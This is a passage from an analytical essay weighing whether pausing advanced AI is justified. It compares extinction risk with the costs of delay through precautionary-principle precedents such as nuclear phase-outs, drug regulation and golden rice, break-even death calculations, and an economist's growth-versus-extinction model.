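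During a pause in AI development, people would still face war, pandemics and the misuse of existing AI. Bostrom thinks that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. But he notes that systems just short of human-level AI might help people make those weapons, so continued development could increase some of the dangers that a pause prolongs. Which effect is larger depends on how long the world spends with AI that can help attackers but can't yet stop them.

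Bostrom puts no probabilities on any of this and says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. He also says that even a failed campaign might help by leading governments to fund more safety research as an alternative to pausing.

The risks of a pause depend heavily on who pauses. If the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, nobody has to create a regulator, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, but he adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A moratorium imposed by one government can last longer, but carries more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A well-verified international ban could also cover military projects, but would need the most powerful enforcement system. A milder international option is for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for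 a fixed time, while inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle.

### Whether a freeze protects the leading companies

After Amodei's essay, critics also objected that a freeze would strengthen the leading AI companies, as NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reported in September 2026. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a lab backed by the United Arab Emirates that he estimates is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that whoever has the strongest model in an industry-wide freeze will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller competitors would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar complaint about a slowdown that the companies arrange privately. Four consumers had already sued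 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that paid AI subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result.

Bellamy and Frosst have an obvious interest in the matter, but so do the companies calling for restraint. Bellamy's argument is sound against a freeze, which would make every company stop where it is, but weaker against a ceiling on how capable models may become. Once the leaders reach the ceiling, a company six months behind can catch up in about six months. A pause by the leader alone would also narrow the gap. So the danger to competition is mainly a reason to choose a ceiling over a freeze, and to let someone other than the leading companies set it.

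Higher prices and fewer competitors also belong in C, which is small compared with the loss from an existential catastrophe. They could decide the matter only for someone who already thinks p or r is very low.

### Whether safety work makes the eventual disaster worse

The countervailing risks so far come from restrictions. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, raise a similar problem for safety measures of any kind. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling in the end. If she falls now she breaks a few bones, and if she falls from high up she dies, so it is kinder to refuse her the chalk. The corresponding argument about AI has four premises:

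1. AI is certain to have a safety failure, by which they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument implies that people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers find this highly implausible and present it as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

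The third premise has some truth in it. The philosophers suggest that if an AI system seems safe, investors may pay for a more powerful one sooner. The second premise is more doubtful, because some safety measures limit the damage from failure as well as making it less likely. For example, the climber might have handles fixed to the rock, which would help her climb and give her something to grab as she falls. The philosophers concede that handles might be a great idea, but they expect limiting the damage from powerful AI to be very difficult, since repairing damage takes far more precision than causing it.

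A worse first failure also doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome overall. They illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, the first successful attack will be on the much bigger town, but the police should obviously save the village anyway.

The first premise is the weakest. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and machines, that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, and that even if AI's power to protect and its power to harm are evenly matched, the power to harm will sometimes get ahead. These are reasons to think that a failure is likely if development goes on long enough, but the conclusion depends on failure being certain. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain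 and causes a loss of 100. If safety measures raise that loss to 150 but prevent the failure altogether 40 percent of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.6 × 150 = 90. Safety measures do harm overall only if they raise the severity of a failure by a larger factor than they lower its probability.

Cappelen and colleagues call it implausible to be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligence might ignore humanity. This is consistent with their first premise, because 10,000 deaths fall far short of Armageddon, but it means safety work might still prevent the worst outcome.

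The argument does little for optimists who think p is low, because it assumes that disaster is certain. And if the climber is bound to fall, she should come down while she is still close to the ground. Cappelen and colleagues therefore mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow.

### Comparing the risks

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel offered a way to keep the precautionary principle without the paralysis that Sunstein described. A usable version has to specify how much evidence of a danger is enough, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the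 less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a rule that an activity "should be phased out or significantly restricted" if it could lead to a catastrophe by some scientifically plausible mechanism. Advanced AI meets that condition. A worldwide enforcement system that could turn into a permanent tyranny may meet it too, so the rule can't consistently recommend an AI ban that needs such a system. One remedy is to require stronger evidence before the rule applies, which works if the evidence about AI meets the new standard and the evidence about tyranny doesn't. Another is to choose a smaller precaution, such as placing outside evaluators at AI companies. The original rule can recommend this because nobody has described a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe.

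Steel's test answers the charge that precaution is incoherent, but it doesn't settle how to choose when both dangers are serious. Sunstein's second premise is easy to accept because any plausible risk counts, however small, but this also makes it little help in choosing the best option. In the arsenic case, estimates of the lives saved each year ranged from 5 to 112. If the cost of the new limit really killed 28 people, the limit would do more harm than good at the low estimate and save a net 84 lives at the high one. A countervailing risk is a good reason to reject a precaution only if its probability and size, taken together, are comparable to those of the risk that the precaution removes.

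Sunstein largely accepts this. He grants that the risks of global warming might be far greater than those of cutting emissions, and says that a precautionary principle amended to weigh the two against each other would be sensible, though less distinctive. He also notes that some regulations reduce risks they weren't aimed at, and these side benefits belong in the comparison too.

The decision rule can include a countervailing risk. Let q be the amount by which a restriction raises the probability of some other disaster, and M the loss in that disaster. Restricting is then the better choice when

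p × r × L > C + q × M

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, a pause removes a fifth of that risk, L is 1,000 and C is 1. The left side is then 20. If a permanent tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, M is 500, and the pause is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 3.8 percentage points. If the pause removes only a hundredth of the risk, the left side is 1, which equals C, so any increase in the chance of tyranny is enough reason to reject the pause.

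Sunstein is still right that people who want a restriction have to count its dangers as well as its cost, and those dangers differ between restrictions. Amodei's outside evaluators need no worldwide surveillance and don't stop anyone from using new chips, so the main danger on Bostrom's list that applies to them is rules that produce paperwork and no safety. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would need a system that could find forbidden research anywhere in the world for as long as the ban lasted. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so by their own estimates the ban is easily justified. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would need much better evidence that the ban would work and that governments would not abuse the powers it gave them.

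## Past regulation cited as proof that caution costs lives

No government has imposed a pause on AI, so most of the dangers of a pause that Bostrom lists are conjectures. To show that caution has real victims, optimists point to technologies that governments have restricted. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power. He called holding it back perhaps the West's worst mistake in his lifetime, and wrote that slowing AI would also cause deaths. The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times in June 2025 that America's drug and nuclear regulators in effect regulate the whole world, because other countries defer to them. Critics of precaution also often cite genetically modified crops, especially golden rice.

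In the decision rule, these precedents are evidence about C, counted in deaths instead of dollars.

### Nuclear power

The usual claim is that fear of reactor accidents has killed far more people than the accidents have, because countries without nuclear power burn coal. The best-known figure comes from *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*. In that 2013 paper, Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have generated the same electricity, about 95 percent of it from coal and the rest from gas. They then multiplied the electricity by the average number of deaths each source causes per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution and accidents, which they put at 28.67 for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear.

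A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing it with coal would cause 8 × (28.67 − 0.074), or about 229 extra deaths a year, while replacing it with gas would cause about 22. The total therefore depends heavily on the assumption about coal. The death rates for fossil fuels could also be four times too high or too low, but even a quarter of 1.84 million is far more than the 4,900 deaths Kharecha and Hansen attribute to nuclear power over the same period.

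However, their figure covers lives saved by reactors that countries built. Blaming regulators for deaths also requires an estimate of how many more reactors countries would have built with less caution. American utilities were already delaying and canceling nuclear plants before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By late 1975, they had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and canceled nine, according to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which attributes this mostly to construction costs, inflation and weak demand for electricity. Safety rules may have raised construction costs, so regulators may still bear some responsibility, but their share of the deaths is hard to estimate.

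The evidence from Japan and Germany is more direct, because both countries shut down working reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Japan replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. Adam Thierer's *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle*, published by HumanProgress, cites their figure of 1,280 such deaths over four years. Neidell and colleagues also give an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projected 130 from radiation. Those add up to 1,362, slightly more than 1,280, but their data on cold-weather deaths covered only part of Japan, and they conclude that higher prices probably killed more people nationwide than the accident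 did.

This comparison doesn't settle whether Japan should have shut its reactors down, because the shutdown could only prevent deaths from later accidents. The 1,280 deaths come to 320 a year. If another accident would have killed 1,362 people and the shutdown removed the whole risk, it would break even at an accident risk of about 23 percent a year (320 / 1,362). Few people would put the risk that high, so the shutdown still looks like a mistake unless a second accident could have been much worse than the first. The evacuation complicates the count too, because it was also a precaution and killed more people than the radiation probably will.

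Germany closed almost half of its reactors immediately and planned to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used machine learning to estimate how the country's power plants would have run without the closures. They found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a social cost of about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of this was the value they placed on deaths from air pollution, about 1,100 a year. Marginal Revolution brought the death figure to a wider audience in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). When Jarvis and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2022, they lowered their cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

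They also compared the cost of the closures with that of the accidents and nuclear waste the closures avoided, which the Japanese study did not do. They concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out was worthwhile. Of the nuclear studies, this one is the best evidence that a government's caution did more harm than good.

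### Drug approval

In 1962 Congress required American drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection in time. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) used the pattern before 1962 to predict that, without the change, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year. The actual average was about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs would have been mostly useless, and he concluded that the law harmed patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would have.

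Peltzman's method attributes the entire shortfall to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) checked this by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs companies produced for a given amount of research spending fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. The law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline.

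Others studied the "drug lag", the time Americans waited for medicines already on sale in Europe. William Wardell, the pharmacologist who popularized the term, estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. But in the mid-1970s its British maker withdrew it from general use because it was damaging patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. An estimate of the lives lost to a delay can't be more reliable than the evidence about the drug, and much of that evidence emerges after people start taking it.

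Later researchers could estimate the harm from both kinds of error. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for quicker decisions. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved up to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. These estimates support the complaint that the FDA had been too slow. They also suggest that much of the harm came from a shortage of reviewers, which a government can fix without ending review.

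Thalidomide is the standard example of regulatory caution saving lives. Doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was too thin and kept asking for more, partly because of reports that the drug damaged nerves. She was still refusing to approve it when German doctors discovered the birth defects late in 1961. The United States had 17 known cases, largely because the company had already given samples to doctors for trials.

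Kelsey stopped thalidomide without knowing that it harmed unborn children, because the company had the burden of proof and had not met it. This was strong precaution at its most successful. She was working under a 1938 law that already required proof of safety. So thalidomide doesn't justify the requirement to prove effectiveness that Congress added in 1962, and Peltzman's study doesn't show that companies should sell drugs without a safety review.

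### Golden rice

Scientists engineered golden rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children every year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that a ten-year delay in approving the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India.

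They assumed that Indian farmers could have planted it in 2002. On cautious estimates of its effect, introducing it then would have saved 5.57 million life-years over the long run, and waiting until 2012 would have saved 4.14 million. The 1.4 million figure is the difference between the two. These are disability-adjusted life-years, which include years of illness as well as years lost to early death, and years further in the future count for less.

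Wesseler and Zilberman then calculated how much hidden harm India's government would have to fear for the delay to make sense. Introducing the rice immediately was worth $2.76 billion, minus the feared harm. Waiting was worth $1.07 billion, because the government might learn that its fears were groundless and introduce the rice later. This figure assumes a one-half probability that the fears would prove groundless and an average wait of ten years to find out. Waiting was therefore the better choice only if the feared harm exceeded the difference, about $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman knew of no evidence that genetically modified crops harm human health.

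The weak point in this argument is the claim that golden rice was basically ready in 2002. Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, called that claim "silly", as quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). They argued that activists and regulators had not caused most of the delay. In the university's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* (2016), Stone said that the rice had done badly in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading research was taking place, and that nobody had yet submitted it to the regulator there. Breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary rice. Activists did destroy a test plot in 2013, but it was one small plot among many.

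Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had taken the date from experienced breeders and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately. To avoid the cost of several approvals, developers had to put the genes into one plant and crossbreed it with local varieties, instead of trying many varieties at once. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation played no part, but it doesn't show that the rice would have been ready in 2002 without regulation. If the rice would not have been ready until 2012 anyway, caution caused none of India's loss of 1.4 million life-years.

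More recent events in the Philippines give critics of precaution a clearer example. Regulators there approved the rice for commercial growing in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit because scientists disagreed about the risks. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that the court barred the rice until government agencies submitted proof of safety. The rice already existed and had official approval, so caution is responsible for the delay since then. The loss may be smaller than in India, however, because the Philippines had already greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. The ruling also didn't block all engineered rice. By June 2026 regulators had approved another, with added iron and zinc, over the protests of a farmers' network, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over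 approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*.

### How often caution turns out to be needless

A few famous cases can't show how common such mistakes are. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected every case they could find in the literature in which someone had complained of needless regulation, 88 in all. They judged only four of the complaints genuine, meaning that regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was not there. Hansen and Tickner repeated the analysis, with the full list of cases, in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's series *Late lessons from early warnings*.

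| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody imposed a regulation | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The complaint ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The restriction traded one risk for another | 6 | Limits on nitrites in cured meat |
| The regulation was needless | 4 | Vaccination against swine flu in 1976 |

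The other three needless regulations were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and extra planting of corn against a blight that turned out to be mild.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of needless regulation is misplaced, but their numbers don't fully support this. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, 36 of the 88 complaints would be justified. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that the team had labeled risks "real" on weak grounds. For example, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement.

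A deeper problem is that their test counts a regulation as needless only if the risk didn't exist, even if the regulation did more harm than good. Reactors can melt down, so Germany's phase-out wouldn't count as needless even if it killed a thousand people a year and prevented almost no harm. Optimists who cite nuclear power argue that the restrictions did more harm than they prevented, and rarely that the danger was imaginary, so a count of imaginary dangers can't refute them.

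The swine flu case shows the opposite difficulty, that a precaution can prove needless and still have been a sensible choice. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the program. By then there were reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and no pandemic had come.

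The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, Ford's program was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5 percent. This calculation ignores the vaccine's side effects, which nobody expected. Experts at the time thought the chance was much higher, because in their experience a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. One adviser proposed a more cautious plan, which was to make the vaccine but store it until the virus spread. That would have prevented the injuries, but might have been too slow in a real pandemic.

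### What carries over to AI

Each side has chosen its cases by their outcomes. Nuclear power and golden rice are famous among optimists because restrictions on them look harmful in hindsight. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covered only cases, such as asbestos, in which people had ignored a warning that proved right. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. The 88 cases also came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, so four in 88 is the share of complaints that held up under one test, not the rate at which regulators get things wrong. Measuring that rate would take a representative sample of restrictions, including those nobody writes about.

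Successful precautions are especially likely to be missing from such lists, because they leave no disaster to point to. People know that Kelsey was right only because other countries sold thalidomide. If every country had refused it, economists might now count thalidomide among the useful drugs lost to regulation. A worldwide restriction that prevented an existential catastrophe would leave no unrestricted country for comparison, so it is unfair to demand a past example in which restraint prevented extinction.

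Optimists can also use the precedents as evidence about p, arguing that because the worst predictions about reactors and engineered crops were wrong, predictions of disaster from AI deserve little weight. A record of false alarms justifies some doubt. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record would contain only failed predictions whether the dangers were usually imaginary or sometimes real and avoided by luck. Warnings of survivable disasters are more informative, and *Late lessons* documents many that came true.

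The most important difference is the size of L. A reactor accident, a bad drug or a failed crop can do terrible but limited damage, which can usually be compared with the damage from doing without the technology. That comparison becomes much less reliable when the worst case is vastly larger than anything in the data. Kharecha and Hansen left out the chance that civilian nuclear power helps more countries build nuclear weapons, because they saw no meaningful way to quantify it. If there had been a one-in-a-thousand chance that this would lead to a war that killed 1.84 billion people, the expected loss would have been 1.84 million deaths, enough to cancel the entire benefit they calculated. Nobody knows whether the true chance was higher or lower, so the example shows only that leaving out a risk no one has measured can change whether a technology appears to save lives overall.

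The precedents are a better guide to some AI rules than to others. A rule that made hospitals wait two years for an AI program that detects cancer would closely resemble the drug lag. Patients could die if hospitals adopted the program too early or too late, and researchers could count the deaths in either case. For a limit on training systems that might escape human control, the precedents help to estimate the harm from delay, but not how likely or how large the disaster would be. Most of the disagreement about AI is about risks of this kind.

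## Lives and benefits lost if AI comes later

Optimists also count losses much larger than those from a late drug or cancer test. If AI will eventually cure diseases, C should include every death from those diseases that earlier AI would have prevented.

Andreessen made the most extreme version of this claim in his manifesto. He listed causes of death that he thought AI could fix, from car crashes to pandemics, and wrote that preventing the AI that would have saved people from them is "a form of murder."

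Bostrom is more careful, because he counts the deaths that AI might cause as well as those it might prevent, and he doesn't describe delaying AI as murder. He points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, so a world that holds AI back isn't safe either.

### Whether delay is a kind of killing

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. Many opponents of an AI slowdown accuse its supporters only of failing to save people. Tristan Harris, who disagrees with these opponents, said on a Center for Humane Technology podcast that they see anyone who slows AI down as "essentially letting people die". These opponents speak of an "invisible graveyard", so called because nobody can tell which patients a missing drug would have saved.

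Andreessen has a better case than this suggests, because a ban stops people who would otherwise save lives. If a child is drowning and a bystander holds back a swimmer who is about to go in, the bystander does something worse than letting the child die by staying on the beach, and perhaps close to killing. A law against training new models resembles holding the swimmer back, while a company that chooses to slow down is more like a swimmer who hesitates.

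But people are sometimes right to hold a rescuer back. Suppose he wants to reach the child by driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers. The child may die if he is stopped, but nobody would call that murder, and whether stopping him was right depends on how likely he was to hit someone. Fortune (2023) made a similar reply to the manifesto, asking about the lives that AI might end. Andreessen's definition is also too broad. By the same reasoning, a visa officer would be a murderer if turning away a chemist prevented a drug from existing.

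The distinction between killing and failing to save weakens the optimists' case. A company whose AI wipes out humanity will have caused the deaths of people who never agreed to the risk, while a government that delays AI will at worst have stopped someone else from saving lives. Anyone who thinks killing is worse should therefore give extra weight to L. An expected-value calculation treats every death alike, so it favors speed more than common morality does.

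### The break-even point in deaths

Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, and about 8.2 billion people are alive. As an upper bound, suppose that AI would prevent every death from the moment it arrived, and that a pause makes it arrive one year later. C is then 62 million deaths and L is 8.2 billion, so the pause is worthwhile if

p × r > 62 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percent

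The pause lowers the chance of extinction by p × r. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers that chance by about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.24 percent. If AI would prevent only a tenth of all deaths, a reduction of about 0.08 points is enough.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5 percent would reject the pause under the first assumption even if it removed all of the risk, but under the second should accept a pause that removed about 15 percent of it. For someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, as Hubinger roughly does, the pause has to remove only 7.6 percent of the risk even at the upper bound. A two-year pause would have to remove about 15 percent. Amodei expects so much from an extra year or two that he presumably hopes for a larger reduction than that.

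This calculation counts deaths, not years of life. A cure for heart disease mostly helps older people, while extinction would also kill children, so counting years could favor the pause. But if superintelligence could reverse aging, each person it saved might gain centuries, and counting years would strongly favor speed. The calculation also leaves out higher incomes, which John Collison raised with Amodei in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) when he asked whether missing out on growth was the real risk. And it gives no weight to people not yet born.

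A realistic estimate of the deaths has four factors:

deaths from the delay = deaths per year × share that AI could prevent × share of patients the treatments reach × years by which the treatments are late

The upper bound sets the second and third factors to 1 and assumes that a year's delay in AI delays every treatment by a year. None of these assumptions is realistic.

### How much AI could cure

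OpenAI says in a policy paper that noncommunicable diseases such as cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes cause 74 percent of the world's deaths. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, cancer alone kills more than 188,000 people a week, which is about 9.8 million a year.

The best-known forecast of what AI could do about this is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom he once mentored, summarized it in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026. Amodei predicted that superhuman AI could soon compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and might reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent. That would save about 9.3 million people a year, or 15 percent of all deaths. If this were AI's only health benefit, a one-year delay would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction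 by 0.11 percentage points.

Little of the forecast progress has appeared so far. In March, Piper (2026) asked in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* where the promised scientific progress was. In August, Transformer reported that no drug described as discovered by AI had reached the market, and Amodei himself wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Enthusiasts were citing a Moderna cancer vaccine developed using machine learning, but its first clinical trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

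That doesn't refute him, because his forecast was about AI far more capable than today's. Amodei still thought in June that such AI would probably take another year or two of scaling (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). But the second factor still comes from a forecast, and nobody has yet measured anything like it.

Cancer may also be a harder problem for AI than predicting the shapes of proteins, its best success in biology so far. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for every protein in the human body. According to Transformer, AlphaFold worked because biologists had spent decades building a clean database of protein structures, the program had a single well-defined output, and scientists could check it. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and no comparable database exists for any of them. Researchers have to grow tumors in animals and wait, and measuring what is inside a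 cell usually kills it.

AI might still help a great deal without inventing any drugs. Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* says that about 95 percent of cancer drugs fail in trials. In it, an employee of the biotech company Noetik describes using AI to work out which patients a drug suits. If that cut the failure rate to 70 percent, six times as many drugs would succeed.

### Trials, queues and slow adoption

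Amodei says a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through testing and approval in either the United States or Europe. At that rate, a drug discovered in October 2026 will reach patients in 2033 or 2034. His forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years therefore depends on finding the drugs almost immediately or on shortening the trials.

Amodei expects trials to get somewhat shorter even without reform, since a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients to prove that it works. He also wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, and early biological signs of success in place of long-term results. Transformer contrasts this with the view of Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, that doctors have to wait five years to learn whether a treatment keeps patients free of cancer for five years, however good it is.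 AI could help identify earlier signs that predict survival, but it would need data from human trials, which run at the present speed.

Slow drug trials don't by themselves make a delay in AI less harmful. If AI discovers a drug a year later and the trial takes 7 years either way, patients still get the drug a year later.

Slow adoption doesn't reduce the total number of lives lost to a delay either. Suppose AI treatments prevent 1 percent of all deaths in their first year, 2 percent in their second, and so on up to 10 percent from the tenth year onward. If they start a year late, the share of deaths they prevent is one percentage point lower in each of the first ten years. That adds up to a tenth of one year's deaths, or 6.2 million, the same as if everyone got the treatments at once, but spread over a decade. Slow adoption reduces the total only if some patients never get the treatments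 or if ordinary medicine catches up first. The first is likely, because millions of people still die of diseases that doctors already know how to prevent.

Because of bottlenecks, delaying AI by a year may delay treatments by much less than a year if other work continues in the meantime. Amodei warns that a flood of new drugs will overload regulators unless governments reform them. A drug that would otherwise have waited a year for review might reach patients no later if AI discovers it a year late. Laboratories would also keep collecting data during a pause, so later AI would have more to learn from.

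Governments can slow AI and speed up medicine at the same time. Amodei wants binding safety tests for the most powerful models, but for drugs developed with AI he worries more about regulators being too slow. A government that improved its clinical trials during a pause could save some of the people who would otherwise die because of the pause.

### Whether medicine needs superintelligence

Fortune also asked whether anybody was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. Much medical AI is specialized software that a limit on the most capable general models wouldn't affect. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized 1,614 medical devices that use AI, according to an opinion column in Townhall. The column argues that a slowdown would harm patients, but many of its examples, such as a program that recognizes heart attacks, are specialized tools that a pause on frontier models wouldn't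 affect.

Doctors and scientists could also keep using today's general models. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that people could still use ChatGPT as they do now if governments stopped anything more powerful from being built. Even Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, expects present systems to help medical research with paperwork and finding people for trials.

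The reply is that general models do medical research too. The Townhall column cites a case study, published by OpenAI in September 2026, in which a general-purpose model helped search for antibiotics. In March, Zvi wrote in *AI #160* about a dog owner who had used ChatGPT and AlphaFold to develop a partial cure for the dog's cancer. He noted that the story may be exaggerated, but thought the technology was real and that getting ethics approval had been most of the difficulty. Specialized programs do best where scientists already have clean data. For diseases that lack such data, a more general system might be better at choosing experiments that would produce it.

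A government can't easily hold back a general model's dangerous abilities while releasing its medical ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, it temporarily stopped the model from answering most basic biology questions, for fear that people would use it to develop biological weapons. As The Atlantic reports, this made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than older, weaker models.

C should include only the deaths that more powerful AI would prevent and existing or specialized AI would not. If today's systems could eventually prevent 4 percent of deaths and superintelligence could prevent 10 percent, only the 6-point difference counts toward C. That is 3.7 million deaths for each year that a pause delays the treatments, and the break-even point is about 0.05 percentage points.

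### Emma Pierson's choice

Pierson hoped that GPT-6 would be a disappointment, even though she has more reason than most to want a cure quickly. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Carriers have a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. Amodei, who was then researching early detection, advised her on how to enter the field. When she was 35, a few weeks before her essay appeared, surgeons removed her ovaries, which left her unable to bear children naturally.

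One of her reasons is that she doubts AI will cure cancer soon. AI has advanced fastest in areas such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can practice without limit and see exactly what happens, but nobody can experiment freely on cancer patients. She had recently advised a survey in which most AI experts expected slower progress than the heads of the leading companies did. She also thinks scientists have barely used the AI they already have. She would cheer for more powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but she fears its wider effects and doesn't think institutions are ready for them, so she is willing to "wait a little longer for a cure."

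Pierson's sacrifice is smaller than it first appears, because she doubts that AI will cure cancer soon and so, by her own estimate, gives up little by waiting. Someone who has cancer now and believes Amodei's forecast would give up far more, and could fairly object that Pierson is entitled to accept the delay only for herself. Her doubts about a cure only lower C, so to persuade that patient she would have to rely on her fears about AI's other effects, which concern p and L.

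The length of the delay also matters, and she wants to wait only "a little longer". On Amodei's forecast for cancer, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.11 percentage points to break even. A thirty-year delay would have to reduce it by 3.4 points, or somewhat less if ordinary medicine cured some cancers in the meantime.

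## An economist's model of growth against extinction

The break-even figures for deaths leave out higher incomes, which are harder than a cure to weigh against extinction because they can't be counted in lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model that measures incomes and extinction on the same scale in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In his model, the chance of extinction worth accepting ranges from one in three to almost zero, depending on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

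### How long to run AI

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how many years to run a powerful AI. Call that number T. Each year of running it raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) at a rate g, and carries a risk δ that it kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year:

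consumption = c₀ × e^(g × T)

chance of survival = e^(−δ × T)

Here c₀ is consumption today. The planner maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by utility, a number for how well off people are, with death at zero. The size of the population and the planner's patience don't affect the choice, because they scale gains and losses alike. The best plan is to run AI until

v(c) = g / δ

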